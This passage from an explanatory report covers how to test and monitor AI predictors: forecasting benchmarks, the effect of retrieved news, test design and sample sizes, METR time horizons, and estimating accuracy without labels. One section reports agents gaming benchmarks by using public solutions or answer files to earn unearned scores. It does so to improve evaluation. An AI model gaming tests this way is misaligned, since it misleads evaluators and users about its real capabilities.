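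The usual measure of such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. Lower is better, and answering "50%" every time scores 0.25. These are scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI and human forecasters:

| How the system produces its forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent, picked at random | 0.1182 |
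| Average of ten agents | 0.1140 |
| A model reads all ten and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| A supervisor searches again where the agents disagree | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with a final correction | 0.1076 |

Averaging helps because the Brier score squares errors, so large ones count heavily. If one agent forecasts 0% and another forecasts 100%, their scores average 0.5, but their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A model that only read the ten forecasts did worse than their plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers.

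The final correction addresses excessive caution by multiplying each forecast's log-odds by √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%. It makes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% worse. Alur and colleagues appear to report the same 0.1076 when they apply the correction to the plain average, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds to the final score.

### When more evidence helps

The value of a search depends on what the forecaster already has. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability and already reflects much of the news. Alur and colleagues gave their forecaster search, market prices, both or neither on 76 ForecastBench questions that came from such markets:

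| | No search | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|
| No market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Market price given | 0.103 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096, so a model that had the price but no news did worse than it would have by copying the price.

Alur and colleagues found that search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that having the price greatly reduces the value of search. The price still makes up for part of what a forecaster without search lacks, so it can hide how poor that forecaster's own evidence is.

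How the system searches also matters. On the wider ForecastBench questions, fixed queries to the weaker of two search services improved the score only from 0.1230 to 0.1217, while agentic search with the better service reached 0.1140. This may explain why earlier studies found no benefit from search. But the choice of service may matter less than these figures suggest. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran eleven bots with the same model but different search set-ups, and their scores were too close to distinguish.

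Search helped much more in a test on live markets, where nobody yet knew the answers. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than answering "50%" every time. The market scored 0.111. Much of the difference between the live test and ForecastBench is probably due to timing, because the ForecastBench questions date from mid-2024, soon after some models' knowledge ended, and the live questions came a year later.

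Prices are harder to beat in busy markets. On 1,610 questions from 322 such markets, the price scored 0.111 and the system scored 0.126 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the price, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price did not yet reflect.

Prophet Arena, the benchmark introduced in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), gives every model the same news articles and market prices, so differences in search don't affect the comparison. On 100 events, models did best with both and worst with neither. They did only slightly worse with prices alone than with both, but adding news made the quality of their forecasts less variable.

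The value of fresh evidence also changes as an event approaches. Some models beat the market when the outcome was still far off, but in the last hours market prices reflected breaking news faster and became more accurate than the models. Across 1,367 events, excluding forecasts from the last three hours, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error.

### When more evidence makes forecasts worse

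Adding news can also cancel out its own benefits. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 yes-or-no questions, first without news and then with up to ten snippets published before the question was. Averaged over the four models, these are the shares of correct answers:

| Topic (25 questions each) | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
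| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All | 64% | 62% |

Each topic has only 25 questions, so no single row is strong evidence. The sports result also conflicts with Prophet Arena, where news seemed to help more in politics than in sports or entertainment. So neither study is a good guide to which topics need more news.

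The models' written reasoning is more informative, because it shows how the news misled them. Karkar and Chopra describe three mistakes:

- Recency bias. Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13, a model without news correctly said no, since the index had struggled to pass 6,000. After reading about record highs and analysts' targets of 6,100, it said yes.
- Rumour anchoring. A model correctly doubted that American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. It changed its mind after reading headlines that such a rise was likely, although the question required the tariffs to be in force.
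- Definition drift. Asked whether MATS applications would open in March, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model switched to that meaning and got the answer wrong.

The first two are cases of an unstable feature. Headlines about a possible event often appear before it happens, but many such headlines are about events that never happen. The third began with the search query.

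GPT-5, the newest of the four models, was the only one whose overall accuracy rose, from 63% to 66%, and it did not get worse on any topic. The other three became less accurate. Accuracy is a safer measure than the Brier score because some of the paper's Brier scores can't be right. A model that is on the correct side of 50% in 88% of cases can't have a Brier score above 0.34, but the paper reports 0.40 for one such model. Perhaps the models sometimes gave a probability for "no" that was scored as a probability for "yes".

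Small models can forecast far worse with news than without it. Lu and Zhang tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 ForecastBench questions, of which 15% resolved as "yes". Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.159 without retrieved news and 0.250 with it. Answering "15%" to every question would have scored 0.127.

The Brier score splits into two parts:

Brier score = (average forecast − share of events that happened)² + variance of the errors.

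Retrieval raised the model's average forecast from 33% to 49%, so the first part rose from about 0.03 to 0.12, which accounts for roughly nine tenths of the damage. The model's ability to rank likely events above unlikely ones improved slightly, from an AUROC of 0.707 to 0.722. So the articles contained useful information, but they also made nearly everything seem more likely.

A control run suggests that articles can have this effect without leaning towards "yes". When Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles on each question's topic, forecasts rose by another 3.6 percentage points on average and the score worsened from 0.250 to 0.272. The model seems to have treated the existence of coverage as evidence that the event would happen. Newspapers write about a possible resignation far more often than about a minister who will probably stay, so a search for news about an event will tend to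 make it look more likely than it is.

Two changes reduced the harm from retrieval. When the model made a separate forecast for each article and the program took the median, the score was 0.222. When a new prompt stressed how often such events happen and a stricter filter kept at most five articles, it was 0.184. Neither matched the score without retrieval. The AIA results show that much larger models use news better, but anyone who runs a small model should check whether retrieval improves its forecasts.

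A model can also react too little to new information. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos gave small open models one news item per question and compared the change in their forecasts with the change in the human forecast on Metaculus (*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, 2025). The models often moved in the right direction, but much less than people did. Part of the difference may come from how the news was chosen. A program picked each item by its similarity to a forecaster's comment, and the crowd may have been reacting to something else.

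### How good AI forecasters are now

The best AI forecasters are now level with skilled people on questions that resolve within months. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It was published by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. In the institute's earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better), and the institute expected parity in late 2026.

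The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent material, filters it for relevance and date, and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first system to rank above the median superforecaster on the benchmark's market questions, which often concern one-off events. A program generates the other half of the benchmark's questions from published data series. Models have an advantage on these because they can look up a great deal of history, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on them in May.

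The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

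The market questions may also not test how well a system chooses evidence, because ForecastBench supplies the market price with them and a system can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 forecasters on the leaderboard as of August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest to doing so.

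Metaculus runs competitions in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions, so the AI systems aren't compared with old human forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and an AI came third. On September 5, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the summer Cup. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

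The Cup is open to anyone, so it doesn't necessarily attract the best forecasters. Metaculus's other series, FutureEval, compares its ten top-ranked bots with ten professional forecasters chosen for their records. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in the spring of 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened. A lead of 20 points means the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the professionals', and a lead of 0.26 means it was about 0.3% lower. The latest lead is far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot.

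The combined forecast of all 274 bots trailed the professional forecasters by 12.08 points, while that of the top ten bots trailed by 0.26. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between forecasters, but not the errors that weak forecasters share.

AI forecasting has progressed partly because systems can consult evidence that people would skip. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The start-up Mantic buys data that public models can't access. Developers can also rerun a system on past questions with different instructions or evidence and see which version forecasts best. People can't get this feedback because they can't forget an outcome and try again.

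### Long-range, conditional and causal questions

These results mostly concern questions that resolve within weeks or months. The Cup covers about four months, and AI forecasters are too new to have been tested over many years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over those longer periods. Success on short-range questions may not extend to long-range ones, because different evidence matters. Last week's news is very useful for forecasting next month but of little use for forecasting 2040, and a rate that has held for ten years is a safer guide to the next four months than to the next 20 years.

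Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust a little for the present, but past rates are a poor guide when the rate is increasing. Astral Codex Ten reports that both people and AI systems who forecast this way have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year, and it did. Events with a 5% chance do happen, and the errors about AI may all share one cause, so this record is weaker evidence than a series of independent errors would be.

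Telling a model to assume rapid AI progress doesn't solve this. According to experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, the model then raises its probabilities on all questions about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

A *conditional* question asks how likely one event is if another happens first, such as a recession if a certain party wins. If the condition is never met, the forecast can't be checked against an outcome. About a year earlier, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its experts expect gradual improvement but still rate the systems below top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new benchmark to measure the difference.

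Even a perfect conditional forecast can be the wrong evidence for a decision. Suppose that the economy is bad now with a probability of 40%. The challenger wins an election 70% of the time if it is bad and 40% of the time if it is good. Next year's economy will be bad with a probability of 60% if it is bad now and 20% if it isn't, whoever wins. Then:

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Bad economy next year, if the challenger wins | 42% |
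| Bad economy next year, if the incumbent wins | 30% |
| Effect of the challenger's victory on the economy | 0 |

A voter who relied on the first two rows would blame the challenger for a recession that had already begun. The *causal* question concerns only the last row. A forecaster can approach it by making separate forecasts for a bad and a good economy now, which removes the difference in this example. Ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, but no study has shown how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out a condition that affects both the election and the economy.

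The institute plans to test AI forecasts in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can't rerun real events such as elections to find the right answer. In Freeciv, they can save a game, replay it many times from the same point and count how often each outcome occurs. A thousand replays would be enough to estimate a probability to within about three percentage points, whereas a real event gives a single yes or no. Researchers can also change one decision in the saved game and replay it to measure that decision's effect directly. Ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts would then all have known right answers, so the institute could measure how much accuracy an AI system loses from one type of question to the next.

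The plan assumes that the loss in the game would be similar to the loss in the real world. That is plausible for mistakes in reasoning, such as confusing the first two rows of the table with the third, but less plausible for the choice of evidence, because a saved game contains every fact that can affect the outcome, while a forecaster of real events may never find a crucial one.

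## Designing a test that predicts performance in use

Nobody can rerun an election or a hospital's operations many times, so most developers have to build their test from existing cases. They have four choices to make, preferably in this order: which settings or periods to hold out, how to score the predictions, how many cases to use, and how often anyone may look at the results.

### Which cases to hold out

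The usual method is to set aside a random fifth of the cases for testing. The test cases then come from the same hospitals and months as the training cases, so a feature that works only in those hospitals and months will also work in the test.

Suppose a developer pools X-rays from many hospitals. Half of the hospitals find the disease in 80% of their patients and the other half in 20%, and every scanner leaves its own mark on the images. Under a random split, a rule that identifies the hospital from this mark and predicts its more common diagnosis is right 80% of the time, which beats a stable feature that is right 75% of the time at every hospital. If the developer holds out whole hospitals instead, the marks in the test set are new, so the rule is right only 50% of the time, 25 points below the stable feature.

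Holding out settings doesn't help much if the developer looks only at the average score. For example, across five hospitals of equal size, feature B from the earlier example might agree with the outcome 90% of the time in four and 40% in the fifth, while feature A agrees 75% of the time in all five. A rule trained on the pooled data follows B and scores 80% under a random split. Training on four hospitals and testing on the fifth, with each hospital held out in turn, gives 90% four times and 40% once, which also averages 80%. The separate scores show that the rule does badly at one hospital, so they belong in the results along with the average.

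A predictor that will run next year should be trained on earlier periods and tested on later ones, with a gap between them as long as outcomes take to arrive. If a loan counts as bad after 90 days without payment, a model built on July 1 can't learn from loans made in May. All of a patient's records should also stay on the same side of the split, or the model can do well by recognising the patient.

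The held-out data should reflect the differences identified in the written comparison of benchmark and deployment. A model meant for new hospitals needs to be tested on unseen hospitals, and a model meant for new hospitals next year needs to be tested on later cases from unseen hospitals. Some differences instead require changing which scores the test counts. The first Epic sepsis model did badly before clinicians had started to act, and holding out 20 more hospitals would not have shown this if the testers had still counted scores from after that point.

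### Whether the ranking changes

Tests under changed conditions are expensive, but evidence suggests that developers can sometimes choose between models without them. In *Accuracy on the Line*, John Miller and colleagues (2021) tested a wide range of image models on ordinary benchmark data and on data from other conditions, such as remade versions of well-known photo collections. They transformed both accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution function and plotted one against the other, and in most comparisons the models lay close to a straight line. Although the models lost accuracy on the changed data, the better model on the benchmark was nearly always the better one there too, whatever its design, training set size or training time.

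Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including tissue slides from different hospitals, where the relationship was weak. Its strength also varies for tabular data. Benchmark accuracy was a good guide to accuracy on the held-back groups in TableShift, but it was nearly useless when models trained on traffic accidents in California were applied to accidents in Oregon.

Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that a test may be unsuitable if models' accuracy on it rises in a neat line with their benchmark accuracy. If an unstable feature's correlation with the label reversed in the test data, the models that relied on it most would score higher on the benchmark but lower on the test, and the two accuracies would no longer rise together. A neat line therefore suggests that the test didn't include the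 kind of change that makes models less accurate when they rely on unstable features.

A line can also hold for a whole test set and fail for part of it. Suppose that B still agrees with the outcome 90% of the time in 85% of the new cases, but only 10% of the time in the other 15%:

| Model | Benchmark | All new cases | The 15% where B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows B | 90% | 78% | 10% |
| Follows A | 75% | 75% | 75% |

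The model that does better on the benchmark also does better on the new cases overall, but it does extremely badly on about one in seven of them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, another 2025 paper by Salaudeen with different co-authors, found this pattern in widely used image benchmarks. Some of the subsets on which models with higher benchmark accuracy had lower accuracy covered more than half of the test set. An algorithm used the models' results to search for these subsets, so they don't show what a typical subset looks like. They are still a good reason to specify the groups that matter before the test and score each one separately.

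### Which score to use

A test should use a *proper* score, which gives forecasters the best expected result when they state the probability they believe. The Brier score, where lower is better, has this property. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has one of 0.30. Average absolute error would instead favor the 100% forecast, with an expected error of 0.30 compared with 0.42 for the 70% forecast.

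The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases. That is fine if a ward has time to check its ten riskiest patients and nobody reads the probabilities, but it makes the AUROC a poor choice for forecasts that people will use as probabilities. The small model Lu and Zhang tested ranked events slightly better once it had news articles, but its probabilities became much worse.

A developer should keep the score of every test case, because an average can hide large changes in individual scores. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared the scores before and after. In the median comparison, the average score changed by 0.7 percentage points, but the scores of individual questions moved by 6.8 points on average, some up and some down. Some of that movement may be random variation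 between runs, but someone who sees only the average can't tell whether the questions most like their own work got worse.

An average can also stay the same because a model makes the same serious mistake with and without the added text. The test should therefore report how bad the worst cases are as well as how much they changed.

### How many cases

To compare two forecasters, give them the same questions and take the difference between their Brier scores on each one. If these differences have a standard deviation of s, the number of independent questions needed to detect a true average difference of δ is

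n = (2.8 × s/δ)².

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% *power*, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With s = 0.15 and δ = 0.01, n is 42², or about 1,760 questions. Halving the difference quadruples the number:

| Standard deviation of the paired differences | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 196 | 784 |
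| 0.15 | 441 | 1,764 | 7,056 |
| 0.30 | 1,764 | 7,056 | 28,224 |

Many published comparisons are far smaller. In the test of Bridgewater's forecaster, for example, adding a supervisor to a plain average of ten agents improved the Brier score by 0.0015 on 498 questions. Detecting a difference that small with 498 questions would require s to be about 0.012, which would mean the two sets of forecasts were nearly identical.

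The formula assumes independent questions, but five questions about one election are not independent. If questions come in groups of five and the paired differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the required number of questions rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, to about 3,880.

Repeated runs on the same cases are an even weaker substitute for new cases. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, runs each agent six times on every task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed on another third, and its results varied on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, six runs on each of ten tasks would measure its average success rate about as precisely as single runs on 14 tasks.

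A developer with a fixed budget should usually pay for more hospitals rather than more patients from each hospital. Suppose that a model's accuracy is around 70% and varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the developer tests it on 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals, the estimate of its average accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Testing it on 200 patients from each of 20 hospitals reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points.

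### How often anyone may look

Suppose 20 models each have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested independently on 500 cases. The standard error of one model's score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 percentage points. The best of 20 such scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 74%. This overestimate is called the *winner's curse*. On new cases the winner will fall back to 70%, and its developer may wrongly attribute the drop to a distribution shift.

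If all the models are tested on the same 500 cases, their chance errors are partly shared, so chance inflates the top score less. Real models also differ in quality. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points around 70%, the top scorer will score about 75% but have a true accuracy of about 73%. Picking that model is still sensible, but its score should not be used as an estimate of how well it will perform.

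The remedy is to choose the model on one set of cases and measure it on another that nobody has used. METR, for instance, adjusts each agent's set-up on a small development set before running the agent on a separate, larger set of tasks. The same rule applies to features, since selecting them on the test cases also spoils the test.

Each score reported on the final test reveals some information about its answers. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no cases and reports the score of each submission. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can submit 500 sets of random answers, reverse every set that scored below half, and then answer each case by a majority vote of all the sets. This final submission will get about 79% right on the test and 50% on new cases. With only 100 random submissions, it will still get about 64% on the test. Few developers would do this on purpose, but anyone who keeps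 the changes that raise the test score is doing a milder version of it. Limiting the number of submissions helps, and so does reserving a last set of cases for a single use.

### When scoring needs judgement

A program can score a yes-or-no forecast, but much of the work people want from AI agents needs someone to judge it. Developers often measure something a program can check instead.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared automated tests with manual review on 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, which were written by the people who originally did the work. The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, and none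 was good enough to merge without changes.

Most of the problems were ones that the automated tests could not detect:

| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

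Apart from problems with the main function, submissions that passed had about as many kinds of problem as those that failed. The reviewers estimated that even the passing ones needed another 26 minutes of human work on average.

The samples are small. If none of 15 submissions is usable, the true share of usable submissions could still be as high as 18%, and if none of four is usable, it could be as high as 53% (upper 95% limits). The two projects also have unusually strict standards, the agent's set-up was basic, and the reviewers were not the maintainers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far behind current models, so the study is better evidence that the two kinds of score can differ than of how much they differ now.

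METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR published notes on the measure's limits by one of its developers. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks. The measure also relies on automatic scoring, which according to the notes creates a bias that is hard to remove. AI companies can train on any task that a program can score, so models will tend to be better at such tasks than at the rest of a job.

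High reliability is even harder to measure. To estimate the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length. Even a model that succeeded on all 300 could have a true failure rate of 1%. Almost none of the tasks could contain mistakes, because if 2% were broken, a perfect model would score 98% and appear never to reach 99%.

The choice of tasks and the estimates of their length add uncertainty. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection that January, the upper limit on Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that leaving out the 15% of tasks that were public made little difference for most models but cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. One attempt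 to correct for errors in task length lowered the best models' horizons by about 30%, although the right correction could be anything from nothing to 60%.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and some that required judgement, and found that performance on automatically scored tasks was still improving exponentially. One of the judgement tasks was to design new evaluations of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Another was to score philosophical arguments, which the models did worse than people.

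Models are improving on such work too. METR rated the best recent evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often human judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%, but that figure is too old to be much of a guide to current models.

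Data from inside AI companies suggest that automatic tests still overstate how well agents do real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original collection. Success rates ranged widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that runs finished models.

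In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam estimates that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time differs between benchmark and deployment by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Those factors are probably too high, because the benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general capability index and METR bases task lengths on the time taken by skilled people who are new to the project. Naam cites an estimate that specialists can be up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold speedup applied, factors of about three and four would remain, which is still a lot for a company deciding what to delegate.

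### Scores that agents earn in the wrong way

An agent can also get a high score without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for such cases in the records of 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks. In one task, an agent had to design a sorting procedure with as few comparisons as possible. The best design known, with 60 comparisons, is public. The agent wrote it out with no sign of having searched for a solution, and got full marks.

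A language model judged the records, and a separate check compared its findings with the logs. For a score to count as misleading, three things had to be true:

1. The test made a shortcut available, such as a public solution or a file with the answers.
2. The agent used it.
3. The shortcut earned credit in the score.

An agent that opens a file of answers but doesn't use it passes this check. There was evidence of shortcuts in 67.0% of the runs on one science benchmark and in 66.7% of the tasks on another benchmark, AutoLab. On tasks that also had a score without the shortcut, the shortcut raised the score by between 0.45 and 1.00. The shortcut rates come from two of the 15 benchmarks, and the score increases come only from tasks that allowed a comparison, so these figures don't show how inflated a typical score is.

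An employer would often want an agent to look up published solutions. Doing so makes the benchmark score misleading only if the problems in deployment have no published solution. In that case, having an answer online is an unstable feature of the tasks, because it predicts success in the benchmark but will be absent in deployment. The most direct check is to run the agent again without access to published solutions and see how far the score drops.

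### Two sound findings that don't add up

Even if every test so far is sound, it may be wrong to combine two of them. Reynolds gives an example from legal research. A model answers 90% of questions correctly when it receives the relevant legal texts. In another study, lawyers who review drafts from a product built on such a model catch 99% of the invented citations. A law firm might combine these results and conclude that its reviewed memos will nearly always be right.

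But the product has to find the relevant cases itself. Suppose it misses a decisive case in 20% of requests. The lawyers have no false citations to catch, so a fifth of the finished memos are seriously defective. Both findings remain true, because the model was never tested on finding cases and the lawyers' test counted only invented citations.

Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because they drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later evaluation that found invented content in more than 17% of answers from each of the two vendors it names.

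Comparing what the two studies measured would expose the mistake in the memo example. Reynolds also describes one that survives such a comparison. Two studies may cover the same systems, requests and kinds of defect and still give a wrong answer together. These invented numbers, per 100 memos, show how:

| System | Defects in drafts | Caught in review | Left after review | Predicted from the average catch rate |
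|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low benchmark score | 30 | 29 | 1 | 3 |
| High benchmark score | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Reviewers catch 36 of the 40 defects, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts that the one with the high score will leave fewer defects, when it really leaves three times as many. Its rare mistakes are missing cases, which are hard to notice, while the weaker system mostly invents citations. Write B for the benchmark score, D for the state of the draft and Z for the state of the final memo. The correct calculation is

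P(Z|B) = Σ P(Z|D, B) P(D|B),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The average catch rate supplies P(Z|D), which is a safe replacement for P(Z|D, B) only if the benchmark score says nothing more about the success of the review once the state of the draft is known.

The simplest solution is to test the whole process, including the review, on a sample of the firm's own requests. Reynolds works through such a test with invented results. The firm develops its product on older files and tests it on 200 later requests of each type. Two lawyers list the deciding cases for each request before anyone sees a draft. The firm also decides in advance that it will accept the product for a type of request if the upper 95% limit on the share of defective memos is below 3% and no false citation remains after the review.

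| Requests | Defective after review | 95% limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a termination clause valid? | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | accepted |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | undecided |
| How much notice is due? | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | rejected |

An average over both types of request would have hidden that the product is good enough for only one of them. One more defective memo changed the result from accepted to undecided, so a firm that expects a defect rate near 1% would need more than 200 requests to show that the rate is below 3%.

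This test doesn't show whether the benchmark predicts anything, because the firm tried only one product, which has a single benchmark score. To find out, the firm would have to run several products on the same requests. It doesn't need to know this for its own decision, and can use published scores only to decide which products to try. It will need a new sample when the vendor updates the model or the database, since the old results describe a product the lawyers no longer use.

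## Judging performance when outcomes are late, partial or missing

A test made before deployment goes out of date when conditions change, so someone has to keep checking the predictor while it is in use. What they can check depends on which outcomes they see and when. A hospital may never confirm the diagnosis for most of the X-rays a neural network reads. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. A forecaster eventually learns every outcome, but perhaps not until a year after making the forecast.

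### Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

A classifier usually attaches a probability to each answer. If there are no outcomes at all, the simplest estimate of its accuracy is the average of those probabilities, but networks tend to be overconfident, so the average tends to be too high. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed *average thresholded confidence* instead:

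1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled benchmark cases that played no part in training.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of those cases with higher confidence equals the accuracy.
3. Count the share of unlabelled deployment cases above the same threshold. That share is the estimate.

Here is an example with ten cases from each side:

| Cases | Confidence in each answer |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62 |
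| Deployment | 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.80, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58 |

Suppose the model gets eight of the ten benchmark cases right. The threshold must then be between 0.74 and 0.81, say 0.78. Six deployment cases are above it, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Using the average confidence in deployment as the estimate instead gives 80%. On the benchmark, average confidence was 7 points higher than accuracy, and subtracting that difference gives 73%. All three methods are plausible, but their estimates differ, and we can't tell from the unlabelled cases which is right.

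The number of wrong benchmark answers above the threshold only has to equal the number of right answers below it, so the two wrong answers don't have to be the two below the threshold. The method assumes that these numbers are also equal in deployment. Garg and colleagues prove that some such assumption is unavoidable, because an arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be worked out without outcomes only if the assumptions leave a single possible P(Y|X) in deployment.

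Otherwise the estimate can be far wrong, as the two-feature example shows. The benchmark rule has a confidence of 96% when A and B agree and 75% when they conflict. To match the rule's 90% accuracy on the benchmark, the method counts all the agreeing cases (70%) and two thirds of the conflicting ones (20%) as right. In deployment, the same count gives 45% + 37% = 82%. The estimate is 82% whichever feature changed, because the unlabelled data are identical, but the true accuracy could be 40%, 90% or 25%.

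Garg and colleagues also prove that their method works in a simple model where a classifier relies partly on an unstable feature, however much that feature's link to the label changes. But the other feature in the model completely determines the label, so P(Y|X) never changes and the shift is a pure covariate shift.

In their experiments, the average error was 0.8 percentage points on natural variations of the ImageNet photo collection, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. When the test images showed new subtypes of familiar classes, the error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points, depending on the data set, compared with 21.6 to 29.9 for average confidence.

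A newer tool calibrates each class separately. A network that has seen mostly healthy tissue tends to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, so applying one correction to both can widen that gap. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) reports 43% less estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. The tool also estimates measures such as the share of lesions found. The study concentrates on changes in how images are acquired, such as a different MRI protocol, so its results are weak evidence about concept shift.

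### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use several networks instead of one. Their method builds on the straight line that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on the benchmark and on new data. Fitting that line normally takes outcomes from deployment, but how often two networks agree with each other can be measured without any:

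1. Collect several networks for the same task. Copies saved at different stages of one training run will do.
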